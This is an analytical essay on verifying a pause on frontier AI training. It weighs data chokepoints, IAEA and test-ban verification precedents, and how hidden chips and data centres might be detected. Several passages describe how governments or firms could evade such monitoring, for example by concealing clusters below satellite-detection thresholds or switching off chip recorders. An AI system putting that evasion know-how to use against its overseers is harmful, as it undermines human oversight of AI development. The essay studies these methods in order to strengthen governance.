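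Such savings in text take a great deal of computation. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that, trained on only 100 million tokens, was still improving at 10²⁰ FLOP, whereas an earlier method stopped improving at about 10¹⁹. One pass over that much text with a model of the best size takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the new method used roughly 24,000 times as much computation. The dataset was also 150,000 times smaller than FineWeb, and nobody has shown that the gains would be as large at FineWeb's scale. These methods would suit a government with plenty of chips and little text. They would be less useful to someone hiding a small cluster, who would be short of chips rather than text.

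### The stock of public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text are good enough to train on, with a plausible range of 100 to 1,000 trillion, a figure that allows for repetition. They give an 80 per cent chance that developers will be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. An earlier version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They chose a later date after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better than books and papers, and that models can read the same text several times.

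That period has now begun, but the training sets that developers disclose are still well below the estimated 300 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for the model it released in December 2024 and 33 trillion for its 2026 model. If it kept growing its dataset at that rate, it would reach 300 trillion around 2030. Some of the leading American companies may be closer, but they publish little about their data. In *A Stargate for Data*, the blogger willdepue wrote in July 2026 that developers would soon reach the limit.

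Existing text would still be useful after developers ran out of new text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the whole stock could support a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the largest known. After that, training ever larger models on the same text could improve them as much as about another hundredfold increase in compute would, before progress levelled off. Much of the stock is already easy to download. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) notes that one public dataset, DCLM-Pool, contains more than 240 trillion tokens, though much of that is raw web text that developers would discard.

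The text also goes out of date slowly. Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the compute that developers use for pre-training grows fourfold. A violator that stopped collecting text would miss recent events but would still have nearly as much text as everyone else for years. The critics of a pause are therefore right that the data people already hold is enough for much larger models.

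### Where recent gains come from

Text from the web is only part of what makes recent models better. Reinforcement learning has brought some of the largest gains, mainly on tasks where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised a model's score on a difficult school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent without any worked solutions written by people.

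This method needs a capable starting model, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. It also takes a lot of compute to run all the attempts. People mainly supply the problems, and willdepue points out that developers found the early ones free on the web but are now running short of hard ones. Anyone with today's datasets already has a large supply of problems but would need chips to use them.

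**Data made by models.** An existing model can write new exercises or rewrite messy web pages as clear explanations. This takes little human work, but it requires a good model and a fair amount of inference. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, a Hugging Face post, cites one project in which training on rewritten pages was 7.7 times faster, and another in which keeping only educational pages cut the text needed about eightfold.

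A model trained carelessly on other models' output can pick up their mistakes and pass them on, a problem known as model collapse. DeepSeek removes mass-produced, automatically generated pages from its web data for this reason. Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that model-generated data had reliably improved models only in narrow subjects such as mathematics and coding. In those subjects, a computer can often filter out wrong answers.

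**Commissioned work** is the hardest source to replace with old archives. Much useful knowledge, such as how an accountant handles an unusual case, has never been on the web, so developers pay experts to write it down or to design new tasks. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese newspaper, describes a project by the American company Snorkel AI and a New York cancer hospital. Specialists wrote eight rules for classifying patients' records, then labelled 3,200 records by hand to test and refine the rules. The resulting model identified a type of cancer with 93 per cent accuracy.

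Willdepue estimates that developers pay outside vendors about $7 billion a year for data, and credits the vendors' work with much of the visible progress of the past year, including OpenAI's lead in mathematics. The Institute for Progress has argued that paid experts and user feedback bring only small improvements at considerable cost. Neither gives a controlled comparison. The progress in mathematics suggests that the Institute is too pessimistic about subjects with checkable answers, though it may be right about others.

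**Distillation**, or training one model on another's outputs, requires a strong existing model and little else. DeepSeek used its R1 model to produce about 800,000 examples, then trained a smaller model with 32 billion weights on them. The smaller model scored 72.6 per cent on the mathematics competition, compared with 47 per cent when DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning to it directly. Even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass over them would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or less than three days on sixteen H100s.

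Epoch AI finds that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the best models from a year or less before. Distillation probably accounts for some of this. During a pause, it would help spread the abilities of existing models to smaller ones, and inspectors could do little about it. It would be much less useful for building models stronger than the existing ones, because there would be no stronger model to imitate.

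A company needs a popular product to collect **user conversations**, so a secret project with no users would get none. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* reports that people were sending ChatGPT around 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025. Assuming 50 tokens per prompt, that is about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than DeepSeek's training set. Most of the text would be repetitive, but a company can use it to find where its model fails. Since a pause would let people go on using chatbots, companies would keep collecting conversations and have a larger stock when it ended.

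### Advertising and survey records

Profiles, purchases and survey answers can be used to train a model to predict people's choices and opinions. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) further trained one of Meta's language models on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) similarly trained language models on answers to 3,362 questions from American opinion surveys. This cut the gap between predicted and actual group answers by up to 46 per cent compared with earlier methods.

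Advertising records are useful in the same narrow way. Meta said in November 2025 that a model trained on advertisements and users' behaviour had raised the rate at which Instagram users acted on advertisements by 5 per cent. That increase is worth a great deal to Meta, but the model is built to choose advertisements.

These records add very little to general ability. Centaur's training data was about 250 million tokens, roughly 1/60,000 the size of FineWeb. The model could use that data only because it had already learned language from the web. Someone building a stronger general model would lose almost nothing if every data broker deleted its files.

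A pause would do little to stop anyone from building models that predict human behavior. One training pass over Centaur's data takes about 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundredth of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. People who worry about profiling and manipulation therefore need privacy law, whether or not frontier training is paused.

### Controlling new data

Data that nobody has made yet is easier to control than data that people have already copied. Guywj's *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint* distinguishes a fixed collection from a continuing supply. The owner of a fixed collection loses any leverage over a developer once the training run ends, while the owner of a continuing supply can still cut it off. Ukraine, for example, lets American partners train models on videos from its combat drones but not take copies away. The videos soon lose their value as electronic warfare changes, so the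 partners have to keep coming back for new ones. Guywj writes about how smaller countries can bargain for access to AI, but a pause could use the same distinction.

A government could ban vendors from producing new training tasks for general-purpose models, or require a license for each contract. Vendors are companies with customers, invoices and large numbers of paid experts, so they would struggle to hide the work. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that vendors check who their customers are and tell the government, much as banks do. They also propose that vendors, and developers above a certain size, report the sources, size and contents of their datasets to an auditor. Nobody has tested these proposals.

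Such rules would work much better on companies than on governments, because a state could order its own engineers and scientists to write the tasks. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Beijing already treats data as strategic infrastructure and plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. A violator could also have a strong model write the tasks in private.

Inspectors could also examine the data that goes into approved training runs. Scher suggests that they look for forbidden improvements, for instance by using AI-text detectors to enforce a limit on synthetic data. Another possible rule would allow no more than 5 per cent of training tokens to be code, to make it harder to build a model that can do AI research. The main Olmo 3 mix would exceed that limit, since code from GitHub made up 6.9 per cent of it. But Scher admits that it may be hard to define an improvement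 in data, and methods for proving what data a model was trained on need more research. These reviews would also miss any training run that inspectors did not know about.

The best-tested control is withholding dangerous biological information from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data resisted relearning this information. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation for training and did no measurable harm to unrelated abilities. Withholding data works less well when the data is easy to find. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on sequences from 110 human viruses.

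Filtering is therefore most useful for results that laboratories have not yet published, and for developers who want to comply. Hausenloy and colleagues propose having scientists mark dangerous documents with registered strings of characters, and requiring developers to exclude any document that contains one. But a violator could search for the strings to find the dangerous documents.

### Strong models from old data on few chips

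The argument from dispersed data would succeed if someone could use the old archives to train a model stronger than today's best on a cluster too small to notice. Sixteen H100s running for a year would need a 2,500-fold gain in efficiency to match the compute of the largest known training run. An eightfold gain from choosing better text would still leave a gap of more than 300-fold, and closing it would only let the violator match a model that already exists.

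Better use of data will not necessarily close that gap. Willdepue notes that a person can learn a subject from one textbook, while a model may need the equivalent of hundreds, which suggests that far better methods are possible. But a method can need less text and still use more computation, as repeated passes and averaged models do. For the argument to hold, the method would have to save computation too. Rewriting and selecting web pages have saved a modest amount, and general progress in training methods may save much more. Willdepue expects fundamental advances to be slow and highly unpredictable, so a government could not count on much warning.

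## How nuclear safeguards work and where the comparison holds

Supporters of a pause point out that governments have already dealt with a weapon whose design anyone could copy. To build a nuclear bomb, a country needs a design and several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. International controls focus on the material, because nobody can copy it. In this comparison, training data and published methods correspond to the design, and chips to the material.

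### Nobody recalled the bomb designs

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, began an experiment to find out how much protection secrecy gave. It hired two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear explosive from public information alone. Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn. Within three years the team had a design for a "credible nuclear weapon", according to the National Security Archive, which has published declassified records of the project. An experienced weapons designer told Dobson and Selden that their bomb was comparable to the one used on Hiroshima, according to the encyclopedia article *Nth Country Experiment*.

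In 1979 the US government tried to stop similar information from spreading. The magazine The Progressive planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge barred publication in March. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The magazine ran the article in November.

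Readers of Howard Morland's article on hydrogen bomb design still had no plutonium. *Nth Country Experiment* notes that basic design questions never seriously hindered any weapons programme after the earliest ones.

Knowledge of how to produce nuclear material also spread. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs from the Netherlands for centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium by raising the share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But a buyer still had to obtain thousands of precisely made machines and run them for months or years, which gave other governments time to notice.

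### Accounting for the material

Countries that joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let it check. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes the methods, many of which are simple. Inspectors count containers, tip them to test their weight, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. For each part of a plant they compare the records with what they find:

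missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

A nuclear plant's records rarely match its measured stock exactly, because instruments are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent. Even an honest operator's records could be off by 80 kg, enough for several bombs. Chips are easier to count because they are whole objects with serial numbers.

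Inspectors save time by checking a random sample. If a store has 1,000 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, somebody who wants 8 kg could empty four of them. For a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one empty can, which Baker gives as the agency's standard for the most sensitive material, inspectors must check about

1,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) ≈ 438 cans

If the thief instead took 0.2 kg from each of 40 cans, checking 56 cans would be enough, but inspectors would need instruments good enough to detect that a can was 10 per cent short.

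Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. If a seal is intact and the footage shows that nobody approached the material, the last count is still valid. The seals are hard to counterfeit, so an operator can't simply break one and fit a new one.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways to cheat, such as falsifying records, substituting dummy fuel, and borrowing material from another site for the day of an inspection. An owner of AI chips could try the same tricks, which is one reason for inspectors to visit several sites at once.

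Declarations are useful even when a government lies, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. Syria told the agency that it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding, for hospital treatment rooms. The shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The agency cited this inconsistency in a report that concluded Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

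### How much, and how soon

The agency defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It combines this amount with an estimate of how long a country would need to turn the material into bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Usual detection deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
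| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 12 months |

The times assume that the country already has the necessary workshops and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. Even so, the first deadline looks too long. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time should roughly match conversion time, but a country could finish turning plutonium metal into bomb parts three weeks before the deadline.

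The quantities are also open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the agency's figure. Adopting the lower figure would require the agency to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. Nuclear safeguards have worked for decades with thresholds that experts consider imperfect, and an AI agreement could do the same.

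An AI version of a significant quantity would have to specify a time period, because the amount of computation depends on how long the chips run. At 40 per cent of full speed, about 80 H100s reach the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and about 960 reach it in a month. In this respect chips resemble centrifuges more than uranium, because a violator can reuse them to train another dangerous model, just as centrifuges can be reused to enrich more uranium.

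Routine nuclear safeguards track material much more closely than machines, which weakens the precedent somewhat. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts uranium at every declared enrichment plant, but ordinary safeguards agreements do not give it regular access to the workshops that make centrifuges.

### Iraq and the search for secret sites

Until the 1990s, inspectors concentrated on the sites that countries declared. Iraq exploited this in the 1980s by secretly working to enrich uranium elsewhere while its declared nuclear material passed regular inspections. Inspectors discovered the full extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

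The agency responded by trying to check whether declarations were complete as well as accurate. In 1997 it adopted the model for the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which countries declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit nearly any location to resolve a suspicion. Baker reports that more than half of the treaty members without nuclear weapons had joined, including most with large nuclear industries.

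During these visits, inspectors can take swipe samples by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Enriching uranium or separating plutonium releases tiny particles, which a laboratory can analyze to identify the kind of material a building has held. Removing every particle is very difficult, so a swipe can expose work that stopped years earlier.

AI training leaves no comparable residue. A chip used to train a forbidden model last month looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. Shavit's method would create a substitute by having each chip record evidence as it works, but somebody running a secret data centre would switch off any recorder the chips had.

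The agency also depends on national intelligence services to help find secret sites. These services watch for suspicious purchases and pass on tips from spies and satellites, though no treaty requires them to share what they find. Inspectors then use their right of access to check the tips, because other governments may not trust one country's spies. A pause would need a similar division of labour, but intelligence services have much less practice at looking for AI projects.

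### Detecting a nuclear test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network that monitors for nuclear explosions using four methods. The network has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337.

- **Seismic stations** record vibrations in the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, so they produce different patterns of waves.
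- **Hydroacoustic stations** pick up sound travelling through the oceans.
- **Infrasound stations** detect sound in the air that is too low for people to hear.
- **Radionuclide stations** collect radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

North Korea's first test, in October 2006, showed how these methods work together. According to the CTBTO, more than 20 seismic stations recorded the small explosion although the network was only 60 per cent operational. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 km away, detected traces of xenon-133, a radioactive gas that confirmed the explosion was nuclear.

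The network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, according to the 2026 *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Detecting radioactive gas is less dependable, because a country can seal a test underground. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* cites an estimate that North Korea contained more than 99.9 per cent of the radioactive material from its second test.

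A dispute over China shows the limits of the network. The United States has accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that an American official put its magnitude at about 2.75. The network recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) cites the Norwegian institute NORSAR's estimate of 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT, far below what the network can reliably detect. In a second statement, Floyd (2026) said that these data alone could not show what caused the events. The treaty allows further checks in such cases only after it enters into force, and nine of the 44 countries that must first ratify it have not done so.

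Governments can also build a bomb without testing it. The United States did not test the Hiroshima design before using it, and South Africa built six weapons without a full test. Test detection is a useful backstop, but it can reveal a bomb only after a country has built it.

### What the nuclear record shows

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Today there are nine. South Africa dismantled its weapons, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. Sweden, Brazil, Argentina, South Korea, Taiwan and Libya abandoned work towards a bomb. Safeguards were only one reason the number stayed low, along with American power and changes of government.

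Baker finds that the strongest inspection system of each kind, including safeguards with an Additional Protocol, had no known major failures. The weaker system that preceded the Additional Protocol repeatedly missed secret facilities, though other governments discovered the weapons programmes, or the countries abandoned them, before any of them produced a bomb. This record is encouraging, but it would not include a violation that nobody detected.

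Inspectors detected a discrepancy in North Korea's plutonium declaration more than a decade before it tested a bomb, but other governments failed to stop the programme. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992, inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites and announced that it would leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

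The 2015 agreement with Iran was meant to guarantee time for a response if Iran tried to build a bomb. Before it, American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb in two or three months. To extend this breakout time to at least a year, the agreement limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium, and capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent. It also gave inspectors access to centrifuge workshops, the closest nuclear precedent for monitoring chip production.

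The level of enrichment matters because most of the work comes early. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, only about seven are uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 988 of the other 993 to reach 60 per cent, and only four more to reach 90 per cent, which is roughly weapons grade. A permitted stock of 60 per cent uranium would have made a one-year breakout time impossible.

Verification worked, but it could not keep either government in the agreement. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, yet the United States left in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended inspectors' access to the centrifuge workshops.

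### What inspectors can verify in Iran

By 13 June 2025, Iran had about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. Dividing the uranium-235 it contained by the amount the agency counts as enough for a bomb gives

440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

The agency itself warned that Iran's declared uranium would be enough for about 10 weapons if Iran enriched it further, as Shafaq News reported.

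Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement over in November. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

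Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can still visit the Bushehr nuclear power plant, and did so in June and September 2026. It was the only site they inspected in the most recent quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). The agency also studies commercial satellite images. In early 2026, these showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium.

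The images do not show what the vehicles carried. The agency cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has, where it is, or whether Iran has stopped enriching. It also cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has, because it lost access to the workshops in 2021. Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, also at Isfahan, the day before the first attacks, and inspectors were due to visit it the day the bombing began. They still do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

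The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) usually aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month. By November 2026, it had been unable to verify Iran's stock for 17 months. It could not conclude that Iran had diverted none of its declared material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In September, the agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council. Four Western governments say there is no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Iran's nuclear chief replies that the agency cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). The agency's director general has said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities.

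The draft AI treaty's last resort, military force, carries the same danger. Bombing a data centre might destroy many of its chips and delay a forbidden project, but the country could then expel the inspectors and move the remaining chips somewhere unknown. Without that monitoring, its next project might go undetected.

### Comparing the two, feature by feature

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Easier to control |
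|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium exist in useful amounts only where somebody has made them | About 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist, many of them in commercial use | Nuclear |
| Physical signature | Radiation and telltale particles | Large clusters use a lot of power, but chips keep no trace of past work | Nuclear |
| Civilian use | Power reactors mostly use uranium far below weapons grade | The same chips can run a chatbot or train a forbidden model | Nuclear |
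| Copying the product | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone with a model's weights can copy them | Nuclear |
| Decay of the threshold | The agency has used 25 kg of uranium-235 since 1980 | The compute needed for a given capability may fall threefold a year or more | Nuclear |
| Number of producers | Roughly a dozen countries can enrich uranium | One company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and another makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors | AI |
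| Visibility of a final test | Stations worldwide can detect all but very small explosions | A developer can test a model quietly inside a data centre | Nuclear |

AI looks harder to control on six of the seven features, but the features are not equally important. The small number of chipmakers gives governments a narrower point of control than nuclear safeguards ever had. The size of a frontier training run also makes control easier. A significant quantity of plutonium would form a ball about 9 cm across, while repeating the largest known training run within a year would take about 40,000 H100s.

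The most serious differences are that models can be copied and that the threshold falls. If the plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen threefold a year, 8 kg would have become 33 grams after five years, and inspectors could not have kept up. Modern centrifuges made enrichment plants smaller and easier to hide than those of the 1940s, so the nuclear regime has had to adapt to better methods. But physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb, and nobody knows of a similar limit for AI.

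Copying also makes late detection less useful. If inspectors learn that a country has built one bomb, they can still try to stop it from making material for a second, but a country that has trained one forbidden model can copy it without any further training.

### Lessons for an AI agreement

Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no harder than tasks governments have already managed with nuclear weapons. This preparation means developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's secrets, and setting up an incomplete inspection system early, with legal powers that allow governments to expand it quickly.

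The history supports that second recommendation. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Inspectors first checked research reactors and later covered all declared nuclear facilities. Washington and Moscow allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before they allowed them for long-range ones. An AI agreement could similarly begin with a register of large data centres and add closer checks after a scare. But the scare could come too late. Iraq had already come close to building a bomb when its secret programme prompted the reforms of the 1990s.

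Cost seems a smaller obstacle. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, less than a third of what 16,000 H100s cost in 2025. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost no more than governments already accept for nuclear facilities, as long as the rules cover only very large amounts of compute.

The monitoring of American and Soviet missile plants is also a possible model for monitoring chip factories. At a few plants, each country posted 30 monitors who lived nearby and watched the perimeter day and night but did not go inside. Everything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a few gates, where the monitors could measure it and, if necessary, X-ray it. Keeping monitors outside could also protect a chip factory's trade secrets. But AI chips, unlike missiles, fit in a suitcase, so monitors would have to search people's bags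 or record each chip before it left the production line.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 IAEA tools to see which could work for AI. One of the most promising is the agency's database of public information. Twice a day, it automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts for analysts to review. Independent researchers could build a version for AI that includes hardware shipping records, without any government's permission. Krawec rates the feasibility of voluntary company reporting as medium.

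A compulsory inventory of the hardware in every data centre gets a low rating because no organisation has the power to demand it. A pause would depend heavily on such an inventory. Krawec does not judge the inventory conceptually unsound, so the obstacle is institutional, and a treaty could remove it. Until governments sign one, an AI database could help find suspicious projects but could not show that there were no others.

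### Objections to the comparison

Many critics think nuclear controls are the wrong model, and they have several good arguments.

**Controls that work only as well as nuclear ones would not be good enough if a single superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe.** Four countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty have nuclear weapons today, including North Korea, a former member. Supporters of a pause can reply that it might only have to hold for a few years, while researchers learn to make AI safer, and that nuclear controls have often delayed a weapons programme for that long. But North Korea took 21 years from joining the treaty to testing a bomb, while an AI violator with enough hidden chips might need only months, so a pause would require faster detection and a faster response.

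**The strongest countries kept their weapons.** The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five nuclear powers keep their arsenals and asked all other countries not to acquire any, whereas a pause on AI would restrain the leaders most. The American and Soviet treaties did limit the leaders' own weapons, but the limits were high, which made cheating less useful. Secretly going from 1,000 warheads to 1,800 gains a country little, but going from zero to 800 when its rival has none could give it a decisive advantage. One reply is that both sides would enter a pause with powerful models already in use, so neither would start from zero. But nobody knows whether existing models could protect a country against a rival's much stronger model.

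**Companies have more to gain from breaking an AI pause than from building nuclear weapons.** A government can ban bombs and still have nuclear electricity, and the treaty promised its members help with peaceful uses in return for giving up the weapon. A pause offers a similar bargain, since companies could continue to sell the models they already have. But the models it forbids are also their next products, so many more people would have a reason to break the rules or lobby against them, including private companies that would never try to build a bomb. Inspectors would have one advantage, because it is difficult to sell a forbidden model to millions of customers in secret. This does not help against a government that wants the model for its own use.

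**AI gives inspectors less leverage than nuclear technology does.** In an essay for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Amir writes, "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor." This is a strong argument against trying to control finished models, but a weaker one against a pause on training, where inspectors would mainly examine chips. Chips already sold are the harder problem, because inspectors cannot count the ones they do not know about.

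## Whether hidden chips and data centres can be found

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, estimate that data centres smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents cannot be reliably found, even if their owners make no effort to hide them. If the owners do try to hide them, the threshold could be as high as 100,000.

### Three tasks, and why the search fails first

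Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that every group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under somebody's control. Governments would have to prevent chips in monitored buildings from doing forbidden work, make sure new chips go to monitored buildings, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

Each of the first two tasks has a crude fallback. Inspectors can cut the power to chips they can't check, which works as well on 100 chips as on 100,000, and governments can halt production if they lose track of new ones. Neither helps against a data centre that nobody has found. The search also gets harder as the compute needed for a violation falls, because small sites give off weaker signs than large ones and resemble many more ordinary buildings.

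Secret chip factories would also become more practical if a violation needed fewer or simpler chips. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to remain easier to find than the data centre it supplied. If governments tracked every new chip from the first day of a pause, they would only have to search for chips made before it. The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared still focus more on chips already being monitored than on finding secret factories or older, untracked chips.

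### What gives a data centre away

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is the best visible clue.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
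| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small air-conditioning units | Millions of American businesses |

A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, less than a third of a football pitch. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and most ordinary buildings that have them are very large. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building therefore looks unusual from above.

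A data centre with the computing power of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips can use the same cooling machines as a hotel. One with the power of 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and its air conditioning is of a kind found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Sharper pictures from aircraft don't help identify these sites, because they have no distinctive features to photograph.

Electricity records can also help reveal a hidden data centre, which draws nearly the same power day and night, while most shops and offices use much less after closing time. An electricity company would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories have steady loads too. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring wrongly flags other work as AI training. Power monitoring also requires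 the electricity company's cooperation, whereas a satellite can photograph a site without anyone's permission.

The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin. It comes largely from a program by Joshua Clymer that picks out data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. It was therefore not tested on any data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, or roughly 3,000 to 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

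If a program wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a country's million largest buildings as possible data centres, somebody would have to check 10,000 of them. Other evidence, such as power records or planning permits, could shorten that list considerably.

All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They describe this part of their analysis as under-investigated and highly uncertain. They use sales records to put an upper limit on what might be hidden.

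### How many chips researchers can trace

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns the world's AI chips, using chipmakers' accounts, analysts' research and news of large purchases. The estimated total was 20.2 million at the end of March 2026. *Largest AI Data Center* gives this figure in H100-equivalents, so one fast chip can count as two or more, though Koopmanschap and Barten describe it as a number of chips.

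Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78 per cent, to named companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. The largest possible hidden cluster would have roughly that many, but a real one would probably be much smaller, since one owner would have to hold all the missing chips to reach that size.

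An ordinary bookkeeping error can also amount to about a million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the researchers found in April 2026 that they had inflated the "other" category by around that much because they had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips.

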